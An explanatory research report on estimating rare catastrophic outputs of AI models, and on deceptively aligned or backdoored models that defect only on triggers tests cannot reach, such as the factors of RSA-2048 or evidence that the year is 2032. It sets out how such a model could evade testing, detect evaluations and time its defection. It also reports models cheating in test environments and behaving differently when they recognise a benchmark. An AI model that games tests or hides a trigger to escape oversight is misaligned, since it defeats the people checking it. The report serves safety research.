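# AI models that misbehave only on a trigger, and estimates of rare failures that depend on the input distribution

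## What a rare-output estimate measures, and over which inputs

Low-probability estimation is estimating how often an AI model will produce a particular bad output that is too rare to turn up in tests. Before a release, a developer runs the model on many inputs and counts the failures. This works well for common failures but badly for rare ones, which have many chances to happen once a model is widely used. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million per message would occur thousands of times a day.

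A failure rate is always defined over some collection of inputs, and the inputs in a test may differ from those the model receives after release. This difference matters most if the model deliberately behaves well during tests and misbehaves only on an input that the tests do not contain. The developer may then have a correct estimate of the failure rate on test inputs but not of the rate after release.

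### The quantity

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a 2024 essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, uses a toy example of a powerful AI engineering assistant, M. A user gives M a project description x, and M returns a suggested action M(x). The developer wants M to be useful and never to suggest an action that leads to large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device.

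Stating the problem exactly requires two more objects. The first is a catastrophe detector C, which returns 1 if the suggested action is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. ARC reserves "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never happen even once. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is terrible but does not meet this definition. The example assumes that the developer has a working C, leaving aside whether anyone can build one. It also assumes that running C on every output after release would require too many resources, since otherwise the developer could block whatever C flags and would have little need for an estimate.

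The other object is the input distribution D, the rule that says how likely each possible input is. The quantity of interest is then

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines low-probability estimation as the task of efficiently estimating the probability that a model M produces a certain kind of output on an input drawn from a distribution D. The task is hard when that probability is too small to measure by sampling. The definition treats M as deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, but Hilton points out in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the same research, that this changes little, because one can add the random bits to the input and let D generate them.

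The estimate depends heavily on D, which is easy to overlook in the formula, and each choice of D gives a different number for the same model. A developer could draw inputs at random from last year's requests, or generate them with a program that writes artificial requests. A red team, a group the developer asks to provoke failures, also amounts to a D, because its members' process produces some inputs more often than others.

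The probability of a harmful answer can differ enormously between similar inputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model's randomly sampled answers to a given prompt were harmful. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² for the model Phi-4. They then had another model write 25 non-adversarial rewordings of the question. The worst of these had a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times higher. An estimate for Phi-4 would therefore be very different if D contained both wordings than if it contained only the first.

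### Why counting runs out

The obvious method is naive sampling, which means drawing inputs from D, running the model on them and counting how often C returns 1. If the true rate is one in a hundred, a few thousand tests give a decent estimate, but if the count is zero, the method can't distinguish a very small rate from a rate of zero.

Suppose the true failure rate is p and the developer runs n independent tests. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper confidence bound on p when no test fails. For small p, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So a million tests without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below three in a million. If the model then answers a billion queries a day, it could still cause about 3,000 catastrophes a day within that bound. Lowering the bound to one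 expected failure a day would take three billion tests without a failure, and lowering it to one a year would take about a trillion.

Naive sampling cannot distinguish between probabilities much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of samples, because the count of failures is nearly always zero. As Wu and Hilton note, that zero looks the same whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. The difference matters when the failure would be catastrophic. At a billion queries a day, the first probability means an expected failure about every ten days, and the second means one about every 270 million years.

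Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from a security company's research lab, expresses the same limit in terms of evidence. Suppose a model fails either once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, and it completes a benchmark of 520 prompts without failing. That result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it hardly helps to tell them apart. Even with a maximum of 100,000 independent trials, a clean result cannot halve the odds of the higher rate relative to a rate half as large once the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. By the same elementary statistics, 520 clean prompts are quite strong evidence against a harm that occurs one time in a hundred.

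Even this modest bound requires independent draws from a stated distribution, and published results of zero failures often don't meet that condition. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits zero and near-zero results that AI developers have reported. One result from OpenAI came from repeated runs of a single task, and one from Anthropic counted challenge tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. Neither count can simply serve as n in the formula. A "0%" reported without a denominator does not even establish that there were exactly zero failures.

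Testing only a few answers per prompt can mislead in a similar way. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When they took only its most likely answer to each request, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each of the same requests, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

### Estimating without waiting for a failure

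Importance sampling is the standard statistical method for estimating the probability of very rare events. The developer draws inputs from a second distribution, Q, in which failures are much more common, and corrects for this by weighting each observed failure by the ratio of the input's probability under D to its probability under Q. Suppose that failing inputs make up one billionth of D and that Q raises the probability of each by the same factor, so that they make up a tenth of its draws. About one draw in ten then fails, each failure counts for only 10⁻⁸, and the average is about 10⁻⁹, the correct rate under D, after perhaps a few hundred draws instead of several billion. Q must give some probability to every failing input that D can produce, or the estimate will miss part of the total. Q should also cover the failures broadly, because concentrating on a few of them produces occasional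 huge weights and an unstable average. The harder requirement is finding failing inputs in the first place. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) observes that for the rarest outputs such searches often find none, and the estimate is then zero.

A developer can instead derive a mechanistic estimate from the structure of the model's internal computation, without observing a failure. In a simple case given by Alignment Research Center researchers, C converts each suggested action into a list of numbers and flags the action only if the result is too large in 20 specific directions at once. Suppose that someone studying M can identify, for each direction, the internal feature that makes the result large, and that each feature is active on one input in 100. If the 20 features are independent, the probability that all of them are active together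 is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Testing could not produce that figure, but each feature's rate is easy to measure because an event that occurs on one input in 100 shows up in a modest sample.

The figure depends on the presumption of independence, which treats quantities as independent until someone finds a reason not to. If all 20 features respond to the same underlying cause, they switch on together, and the true probability is 1/100, which is 38 orders of magnitude higher than the estimate. Measuring each feature separately would not reveal which probability is right. The method is therefore useful only to the extent that it detects such connections inside the model.

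ARC's essay gives a small example of an estimator getting a probability wrong. A network's first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input and passes on the result. Its second layer computes the same function again and outputs 1 if the two results agree. They always agree, so the probability that the network outputs 1 is 1. An estimator that works through the network one layer at a time, without tracking how the first result was computed, treats the two results as independent coin flips and estimates the probability as one half.

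Hilton describes mechanistic estimation as deductive and sampling as inductive. When sampling turns up a failure, we assume that whatever caused it will also be at work elsewhere, without knowing the cause. A mechanistic estimate has to identify the cause, which gives it an advantage where search is hopeless. Wu and Hilton mention a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit value that is quick to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody can find an input that yields a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of that hash's probability, one in 2²⁵⁶. On real language models the advantage is so far mostly hypothetical. In Wu and Hilton's experiments on small transformers, importance sampling did better.

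### Models that choose when to fail

All of these methods treat a failure as a chance event, like a bridge collapsing. A deceptively aligned model would instead fail by choice. It would have bad aims but behave well in training and testing so that it could act on them later, and it would look for signs that it had left the test environment. The input, or property of inputs, on which it switches to bad behaviour is its trigger, and the bad behaviour is its defection. In the engineering example, the assistant would give sound advice throughout testing and suggest the doomsday device only when it had concluded that somebody would build it.

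The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a deceptively aligned model with one that contains a backdoor, which is a bad behaviour that someone has deliberately tied to a trigger. Both models behave normally on ordinary inputs and differently on the trigger. An attacker inserts a backdoor, whereas deceptive alignment would come out of normal training, and its trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning about its situation. That trigger may be whatever the model treats as the best evidence that it is no longer in danger of being caught, so a developer looking for it cannot assume that it is a random string or an odd phrase.

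An input can be missing from a test in three ways, and when a model fails by choice, a clean test result means something different in each.

**The input is rare under D.** Let D be a random draw from the assistant's real requests, and suppose that M gives catastrophic advice on one unusual kind of dam project, which makes up one request in 50 million. A million tests will show no failures about 98% of the time. The 3/n bound is then correct, since the failure rate is below three in a million, but it is too weak to be reassuring. A billion requests a day would include about 20 of these projects. The developer needs to run more tests to find the failure. With 150 million, the chance of catching it is about 95%, and importance sampling could catch it with fewer.

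**D can produce the input, but only with extremely small probability.** Suppose the trigger is one particular string of 64 hexadecimal digits in the project description, and D adds a random string of that length to every request. Each test then has a chance of about 10⁻⁷⁷ of containing the trigger. A billion tests a second since the beginning of the universe would have had less than one chance in 10⁵⁰ of finding it. The clean result is again correct as a statement about D, and the true failure rate under D is far lower than the test can show. But the test only measures how often random strings set off the model, and it offers no protection against the actual concern, which is that someone who knows the trigger will type it in.

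**The input lies outside D's support,** so D gives it a probability of exactly zero. Suppose D draws at random from an archive of last year's requests, and the trigger is the specification of a reactor that an engineering firm will design next year. A clean result doesn't show what M does with that specification, and a better estimator wouldn't help. Importance sampling could draw the trigger from Q, but the correction would then multiply the failure by zero, the trigger's probability under D. A perfect mechanistic estimate over the same D would also leave the trigger out, which is correct because the developer asked for the probability of failure under D.

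The last two cases both involve never-sampled inputs, meaning those to which every distribution the developer can write down or sample gives zero or astronomically small probability. The developer partly controls which of the two cases an input falls into, because they can widen D. At the extreme, D could be uniform over all possible inputs up to some length, which would include every catastrophic input up to that length. Wu and Hilton propose a similar approach to detecting deceptive alignment, in which D is made wide enough to give at least some probability to any input that could arrive after release, and the estimate is then made over that D. But a D this wide produces mostly gibberish and gives a realistic trigger only a minute probability. Widening D therefore doesn't help estimates that rely on sampling, but it could help a mechanistic estimate, since a method that analyzes the model's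 structure could in principle distinguish 10⁻⁷⁷ from zero.

Better statistics over a narrow D do not achieve this. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. A developer can check this bound after every test and stop whenever it is low enough, which a bound calculated for one fixed n does not allow. This is a real improvement for the dam project, but the guarantee applies to a fixed distribution of deployment inputs. The method can correct for tests drawn from another distribution only if the difference is known. Forecasts from past use also depend on the input distribution. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) projects risks at large scale from a small set of test queries, and states the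 hope that historical queries represent future ones. That hope seems fair for many ordinary risks, but it fails for a model whose trigger has not appeared in past queries.

### The argument from the deceiver's mistakes

ARC's first answer to deception does not require the developer to know the trigger. A deceptively aligned model has to decide, for each input, whether it is facing a test or a real opportunity to defect. However good it is at this, it will presumably sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity and defect where C can detect it. A benign model does not make this mistake, so the deceptive model has a higher failure rate under D, even if both rates are far too low for testing to detect.

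Suppose the deceptive model makes this mistake once in a trillion tests. A developer who runs a billion tests will almost certainly not see it. A good estimator would give a probability of about 10⁻¹² for the deceptive model and a much smaller one for the benign model, so the developer could reject the deceptive model without ever seeing it misbehave.

An error of a factor of a thousand in the estimate would do little harm, because the gap between benign and deceptive models should be wide. Catastrophic actions, such as producing a working plan for a doomsday device, are complicated, so many unrelated things would have to go wrong together for a benign model to take one, as in the calculation that gave 10⁻⁴⁰. In a deceptive model, a single decision to defect causes them all. This common cause breaks the presumption of independence, and an estimator that finds it inside the network should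 raise its answer from the product of many small probabilities to the probability of that one decision. Wu and Hilton add that the definition of catastrophe must be demanding enough that no model could meet it by accident, since otherwise false alarms from benign models would close the gap.

The argument also covers a deceptive model that cannot tell tests from deployment. Such a model could defect at random, rarely enough to pass testing but often enough to succeed eventually, because a model normally handles far more inputs after release than before. If it defected on one in 100 billion inputs, a billion tests would have a 99% chance of containing no defections, but at a billion queries a day in deployment, a defection would occur about every 100 days. Since tests and deployment look alike to this model, its defections have the same probability under D as in use, and an estimate over D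 would include them.

This all assumes that, on inputs drawn from D, the deceptive model has some chance of mistaking a test for a real opportunity to defect. If it instead mistakes a real opportunity for a test, it only misses a chance to defect, and the developer learns nothing. A patient model can therefore make fewer mistakes of the first kind, and more of the second, by requiring stronger evidence before it defects, which lowers its failure rate under D.

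How far the rate can fall depends on whether a real opportunity can contain evidence that a test cannot reproduce. ARC concedes in the same essay that such evidence may exist. If the model expects to meet a particular input after release, and the developer does not know of that input or cannot produce it, then no estimate over the developer's D will show how the model behaves on it. The essay suggests that the model might wait for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it thinks somebody will one day solve. For example, a model waiting for the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored, could check any proposed answer with one multiplication and almost no chance of error.

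## The model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048

Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC, introduced the RSA-2048 example while discussing the limits of adversarial training. In adversarial training, an adversary (a person or another model) searches for inputs on which a model behaves badly, and the developer then trains the model to behave well on those inputs. The adversary may miss some of them. One remedy is to let it study the model's internal computation. For example, a model might predict whether each input could have appeared in training and misbehave whenever it predicts that the input could not have. An adversary that sees only the model's outputs might never discover this, but one that can read the computation learns what kind of input to look for.

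Christiano's example shows how that remedy can fail. The model picks a cryptographic puzzle, such as finding the two prime factors of RSA-2048, and behaves badly whenever, and only when, an input contains the solution. An adversary could understand this policy perfectly and still be unable to produce an input that triggers the bad behavior, because that would require factoring the number. If someone publishes the factors after the model's release and they reach the model in an input, it will behave badly.

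### Easy to check, hard to find

RSA-2048 comes from the RSA Factoring Challenge, a public contest, so a model could memorize the number from its training data. A computer can easily check a proposed pair of factors with one multiplication. If each factor has 1,024 bits, or about 309 digits, schoolbook multiplication takes roughly a million one-bit products.

Finding the factors is far harder. In 2020, researchers factored RSA-250, an 829-bit number from the same contest, using the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing time on a single processor core. Under the standard formula for the best known method on ordinary computers, factoring RSA-2048 would take roughly a hundred billion times as much work.

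A large quantum computer could factor RSA-2048 much faster. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a number of this size would take 20 million noisy qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and eight hours. In 2025, Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. Both estimates assume that about one operation in a thousand goes wrong. Nobody has announced a machine close to that size, but whoever builds one may well try it on RSA-2048, because the number is a famous benchmark.

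In the essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger extends the example to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy, even one that nobody knows can be satisfied. For example, a model could wait for an input whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros. Such an input almost certainly exists, because there are far more possible inputs than hashes, but nobody has proved it. By contrast, mathematicians know that RSA-2048 is not prime, so its factors must exist.

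The all-zeros hash would be a poor trigger, however. Nobody has any prospect of finding an input that produces it, even with a quantum computer, so the model would probably wait forever. A deceptive model needs a trigger that the developer cannot produce now but that somebody will produce while the model is still in use. Most puzzles that meet the first requirement do not meet the second.

### The size of the training signal

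A developer who suspected this trigger could add guesses at the factors to D, for example by inserting a random 1,024-bit prime into each project description. There are about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ numbers of that length, and about one in 710 is prime, which leaves roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰⁵ primes. Two of these divide RSA-2048, and the model could find either one from the other by division, so each draw has a probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰⁵ of giving the model both factors.

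A model could get past naive sampling without such a rare trigger by defecting at random. Hubinger considers the rate of random defection that would give it the best chance of success. Suppose success means passing every test and then defecting at least once, and the model handles a thousand times as many inputs in deployment as in testing. At the best rate, it succeeds about 99% of the time. With a billion tests, that rate is about 7 × 10⁻¹² per input, which a good mechanistic estimator might detect. Waiting for the factors lowers the rate under D by more than 290 orders of magnitude. The trigger therefore matters most against a developer who already has a good estimator.

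David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argued in 2025 that training against the estimated probability of catastrophe would achieve nothing in this case. Any distribution that the developer constructs in advance will give the correct factors an astronomically low probability, so even a perfect estimate of the probability of catastrophe would be astronomically low. The effect of training against it would be lost in the noise, and the model's plan would probably stay the same.

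Training on this estimate would provide almost no usable signal for changing how the model responds to the trigger. Let t be the probability that the input distribution D produces the trigger, about 10⁻³⁰⁵, and let q be the probability that the model defects when it sees the trigger, which is close to 1. The estimate is then tq. Training changes each of the model's parameters, its adjustable internal numbers, according to how strongly a small change in that parameter would affect the estimate, and this effect is t times the effect on q. The smallest positive number that the common 32-bit format can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so a computer using that format would round the whole signal to zero. More precise arithmetic would preserve the signal, but random variation in the rest of training would still be far larger.

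An obvious fix is to train against the logarithm of the estimate instead. The following analysis of that idea is this report's own, not Matolcsi's or ARC's. The logarithm of tq is log t + log q. If t stays fixed, changing the model affects only log q, so the factor of 10⁻³⁰⁵ drops out of the training signal. Halving the model's probability of defecting on the factors would reduce the logarithm by the same amount whether t was 10⁻³⁰⁵ or one in ten. The small size of the estimate therefore does not by itself prevent this training from working.

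But the fix works only if the trigger accounts for most of the estimated risk. Suppose the model also has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ of taking a catastrophic action by accident, as in the earlier example of 20 independent features. The total probability is 10⁻⁴⁰ plus about 10⁻³⁰⁵ from the trigger. Removing the deliberate defection would change the logarithm of this total by only about 10⁻²⁶⁵, far less than any realistic error in the estimate. To avoid this problem, the developer would have to separate the trigger's contribution from the rest, which requires first finding the trigger in the model.

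Training to lower the logarithm could also reward the wrong change. If the model also required the factors of a second number of the same size before defecting, the base-10 logarithm of tq would fall by about another 305. Making the model a thousand times less likely to defect on the factors of RSA-2048 would lower it by only 3. Unless training removed the defection completely, it could therefore lower the logarithm much more by making the trigger rarer than by making the model safer when the trigger appears.

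The developer needs to know q, the probability of defection given that the factors are present. The main replies to Christiano's example try to find or reduce q without the factors.

### Describing the input instead of producing it

Christiano's own reply makes the adversary's job easier by letting it describe a bad input instead of producing one. He calls such a description a pseudo-input. For this model, it would be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The developer then penalizes the model if it would misbehave on an input that fits the description. The general method, relaxed adversarial training, trains against descriptions or distributions of bad inputs when nobody can find the inputs themselves. The Alignment Research Center expects its estimators to serve as one form of this method, in which the adversary supplies a distribution.

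Hubinger quotes two conditions that Christiano set for pseudo-inputs. First, it must still be easy enough for the model never to behave unacceptably on any of them. Second, if the model does behave unacceptably on one, the adversary must be able to find it easily. Honest mistakes don't count as unacceptable, so a model can meet the first condition without being perfect at its job.

These conditions conflict if the adversary can use any description. It could describe "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone", and every model would fail on that description by definition. Christiano therefore wanted to rule out such descriptions while allowing ones like "an input that contains X".

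Hubinger's formal version replaces this restriction with a probability. He treats a pseudo-input as a condition, α, that an input either meets or does not. The adversary looks for a condition that makes the following product large:

Pr[x meets α] × Pr[M behaves unacceptably on x, given that x meets α],

where x is an input that the model receives in deployment. A far-fetched condition now does little harm, because the first probability is tiny.

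This greatly raises the estimate for RSA-2048, because the first probability is now a forecast about the world, which forecasters can make without knowing the factors. Suppose they see a 10% chance that somebody will publish the factors while the model is in use, and expect the factors to appear in one input in a million after that. The first probability is then 10⁻⁷. If the model always defects on the factors, the product is also 10⁻⁷, nearly 300 orders of magnitude larger than the estimate from random guesses.

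The second probability is harder to estimate. Hubinger acknowledges that nobody can measure it by sampling, since a sample might have to contain the factors of RSA-2048. He hopes that an amplified version of the model could estimate it. Amplification means giving the model extra help to make it more capable, and Hubinger thinks this help should include people, at least at first. The amplified model should know about every condition that the original model knows about. It only has to consider conditions that the original model can test for, because any others should not affect whether the original model defects.

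This relies on a possibly deceptive model to help expose itself. To address this, Hubinger proposes checking the model so often that it cannot learn to deceive its overseer between checks. If a check finds a problem, the developer searches earlier versions for the point where it began and retrains from just before then. For the RSA-2048 model, this would mean catching the policy soon after it forms. Hubinger also notes that the amplified model needs a good picture of how deployment differs from training, and that this knowledge could help a deceptive model choose when to defect.

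One objection to pseudo-inputs is that no input may fit the description. If the adversary finds that a model would misbehave on an input whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros, the developer can't be sure that such an input exists. The developer could require a proof, but the adversary can provide one for RSA-2048 and not for the hash. Without that requirement, the developer may penalize a model for its behavior in an impossible situation. Hubinger's version handles the hash example well, because an input that nobody will ever find has almost no chance of appearing in deployment, so the developer can safely give it almost no weight. Open mathematical questions are harder to handle when a solution may not exist but somebody could plausibly find one soon.

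A more serious objection is that the adversary may be unable to find the right description, because the part of the network that tests for the trigger could be scrambled beyond recognition. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, reports that most cryptographers believe in a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. As the account describes it, the technique could rewrite a program so that studying the new code reveals nothing practical beyond what the program does with its inputs. If a model's weights were obfuscated this way, analyzing the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. Later work on hidden backdoors makes this concern more precise.

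ARC therefore plans to watch the model during training and record each new structure as it forms. If the RSA-2048 check began as an ordinary multiplication and became scrambled later, the record would contain the readable version. The researcher acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of using such observations to improve an estimate.

### Estimating over inputs that nobody can sample

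Hilton suggests that the developer could include the trigger in the distribution without producing it. A mechanistic estimator works from a description of D, so the developer might be able to define D by a property of its inputs. Hilton's example is the distribution of inputs that hash to a long string of zeros. For RSA-2048, the developer could define a distribution D′ of project descriptions that contain the two factors. Nobody can sample from D′, but it is well defined, and the probability of defection under it is q.

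The definition of D′ implies that the two numbers in the input multiply to give RSA-2048, and the model multiplies the same two numbers and checks whether the result is RSA-2048. To find q, the estimator would have to connect these two facts. An estimator that didn't might treat the model's result as a random 2,048-bit number and put the chance of a match at about 10⁻⁶¹⁷. This is the same kind of error as in ARC's example of a network that computes one function twice. An ordinary multiplication might be simple enough for a better estimator to recognize, but a scrambled one might not be.

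Even with a perfect estimator, the developer has to know that the trigger is the factorization of RSA-2048 before they can define D′. The trigger could just as well have been based on another number or a different kind of puzzle, and a distribution built around RSA-2048 would then miss it. Most of the work is therefore finding the trigger by examining the model. When an audience member asked Hilton whether the real goal was to find the internal feature that leads to the catastrophe, he replied that ARC uses the estimation problem to motivate algorithms that search the model's structure. But if such a search shows that the factors of RSA-2048 trigger the misbehavior, the developer hardly needs an estimate, because they already know that the model is dangerous and can try to remove the part responsible.

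Hilton's idea would be more useful if the developer knew roughly what kind of trigger to expect. Suppose the developer lists 1,000 well-known puzzles that have solutions nobody has found, and defines D′ as inputs containing the solution to one of them, chosen at random. If the model's puzzle is on the list, a good estimator would put the probability of misbehavior on D′ at about one in 1,000, which is easily large enough to train against. A list of famous puzzles has a fair chance of including the right one, because the trigger can appear only if someone solves the puzzle and publishes the answer. A puzzle the model invented would be harder to guess but would probably never be solved. The list would not cover triggers that aren't puzzles.

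### Forcing the check to pass

In another proposal from discussions of Christiano's example, the adversary edits the model so that its check for the factors returns a positive result even when they are absent. If the check ends in a single internal value, changing that value would be enough to make the model defect on an ordinary request. The adversary would then see the defection without having to factor RSA-2048.

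This test assumes that a deceptive model is easier to make misbehave than an aligned one. The assumption is plausible because a deceptive model already has bad aims and only needs a reason to act on them, whereas an aligned model would have to acquire such aims. If it holds, the developer could measure the smallest edit that produces a catastrophe and reject the model if that edit is tiny. The developer could also train the model until no small edit produces a catastrophe.

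Some harmless models may also fail the test. A model that helps defend computer networks, for example, might need to predict what a hostile AI system would do, and a small edit could make it carry out the predicted attack. The developer would then reject a useful model, or damage its ability to predict attacks by training the problem away. A defection after an edit is therefore stronger evidence if the developer can show that the edited value tests for something in the input.

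Edits can also put the network into a state that no real input would cause. ARC raises a related problem for its estimators. A network could check whether its internal values are consistent with one another, and these checks would always pass on real inputs but might fail after an edit. A deceptive model could defend itself by computing the product of the two numbers in two places and behaving well if the results disagreed. A benign model might behave strangely after an edit just because its internal values no longer made sense.

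Obfuscation is a problem here as well. If the check has no single readable result, the adversary may not know what to edit. Making the model compute as though it had seen the factors could then require arbitrarily large changes. A large enough change can make almost any model behave badly, so the test would no longer separate deceptive models from aligned ones.

### What remains, and how likely such a model is

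ARC's concession about inputs that the developer cannot produce covers more than RSA-2048. Its essay on tail risk also suggests that a model might predict the future from "arcane sociological principles" and wait for a situation it expects to arise. The developer would then have no number to factor and no obvious list of candidates to search. ARC hopes to understand future inputs as well as the model does, so that the estimate accounts for any opportunity the model expects. For RSA-2048, this would mean using the model's belief that somebody will probably publish the factors. Matolcsi reports that ARC accepts it will need more sophisticated methods for such cases, but he did not think anyone had proposed a solution.

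In the later account, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is less worried about the inputs themselves. Nobody can work out from theory how often people ask for homework help, so the developer has to learn this from data. The researcher considers this safe because, although training may have shaped the model to fool us, nothing has shaped the world's data to do so. This is reasonable for ordinary requests, but it doesn't settle the RSA-2048 case. A deceptive model can use as its trigger a future event that past data does not contain, so even an accurate description of past inputs would miss it. The researcher adds that ARC has so far spent very little time on concrete problems involving real-world data.

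None of this makes it likely that a real model will wait for the factors of RSA-2048. Christiano called the example silly. Matolcsi accepts the problem but worries more that low-probability estimation may not work at all, even in less extreme cases. The example is mainly useful for testing claims about the worst case. A claim that a method would catch any deceptive model is false if even one possible model would escape it, however unlikely that model is.

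Likelihood matters more to a developer deciding which risks to work on first. Ordinary training gives a model no direct reason to develop a check for the factors of RSA-2048. But a deceptive model might have a general policy of defecting only when it has conclusive evidence that it is no longer being tested, and it might recognize the factors as such evidence. Such a model might have no dedicated RSA-2048 check to find, although its general policy could influence its reasoning on many ordinary inputs.

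Waiting is also risky for the model, because the developer may replace it first. Suppose each year there is a 5% chance that somebody publishes the factors and a 50% chance that the developer retires the model. The factors would be published before the model is retired in about one case in ten. Unless the model expects its successors to carry out the same plan, it has a strong reason to accept weaker evidence that arrives sooner, such as news reports from a later year.

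## The model that checks whether the year is 2032

A model can be set to misbehave only after a future date without using any cryptography. Hilton describes a model that checks every input for evidence of the current year, such as the dates on newspaper articles. It behaves exactly as its developer wants when it infers that 2032 has not arrived, and does something completely different once it infers that 2032 has arrived. Researchers have deliberately trained models to react to a year stated in the prompt, but this model infers the year from whatever evidence it has, and its developer does not know that it is doing so.

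The year is a sensible trigger for a deceptively aligned model. Nobody can train or test a model today on documents written in 2032, so an input that really comes from that year is strong evidence that the model has been released. Hilton hopes that examining the model's internals would reveal where its computation branches on the year, and that the developer could then cut off the bad branch. A developer who can only run the model has to produce inputs that the model classifies as coming from 2032.

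### Why changing the dates may fail

The developer could change the dates on this year's news articles, but Hilton expects an intelligent model to notice that the rest of the article doesn't fit. For example, an article dated March 2032 that names the 2026 US president as the current president conflicts with the constitutional limit of two terms, because that president's second term ends in January 2029. The developer can change the name too, but the prices, phone models, people's ages and names of other officials may still be wrong. The model could infer from any of these errors that it is being tested, and it would then behave well.

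Developers already see this problem with current models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a news report on how OpenAI measures alignment, stronger models more easily detect synthetic data and inconsistent tool replies. Newer models can therefore recognize a test as artificial when older ones did not. Even simulations built from real, anonymized conversations can fail if the simulated tool replies are inconsistent. A news article with altered dates has the same weakness, since it also mixes real and artificial content.

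The report also describes a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared six models' behavior on a safety test with their behavior in similar real uses of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real uses, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated. Because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has, the study does not show how often a model mistook a test for real use, which is the mistake that would expose a deceptive model.

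In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) directly asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

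These models were well short of perfect, which helps the developer. But a model that waits needs only a few real opportunities that it can identify with near certainty, and an AUROC score doesn't show how well it could find them. The measure also assumes that models answer honestly. Nobody has tested that assumption, and a deceptively aligned model would have a reason to answer dishonestly.

Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one test environment, and in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without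 it and 53% with it.

Anthropic has also looked for this effect inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged awareness of being tested to have shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether the choices became better or worse. Either is possible, and the six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study did worse on the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements about being tested have little effect on their behavior.

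This supports Hilton's premise that a capable model will often detect that an input has been crudely altered, but it isn't evidence that any real model would start misbehaving on a certain date.

### Randomizing the details

Hilton replies that the developer can write a template for a news article from the future instead of a single convincing article. They leave blanks for details nobody can know yet, such as the president's name, and fill each blank at random from a list of possibilities. Most of the resulting articles will look wrong to the model, but if enough details vary, at least one possible article should look right. The developer doesn't need to know which one it is or ever draw it, as long as the distribution gives it a probability large enough for a good estimator to detect.

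If the developer suspects that a future date triggers the model's misbehavior, they can test for it without guessing the year. They can draw the year uniformly from 2027 to 2060, and 29 of those 34 years are 2032 or later.

The next step is to look inside the model for the computations that check these details. Hilton imagines finding three neurons, one that checks the president's name and two that check other things, and seeing from the model's structure that it would behave badly if all three fired at once. The estimator then calculates how often this would happen over the distribution, and the developer selects or trains a model with a lower probability.

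Suppose each of the three detectors fires on one article in 1,000. If they fire independently, all three fire on the same article with probability (1/1,000)³, or 10⁻⁹. In a million sampled articles, each detector would fire about 1,000 times, which is enough to measure its rate to within a few percent. But the expected number of articles on which all three fire is only 0.001, so there is a 99.9% chance that the developer would see no defection.

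The same million articles partly test the presumption of independence. Any two of the detectors should fire together about once if they are independent. If two fire together 200 times, they are clearly related, and the estimate rises to 2 × 10⁻⁷, assuming the third is still independent of them.

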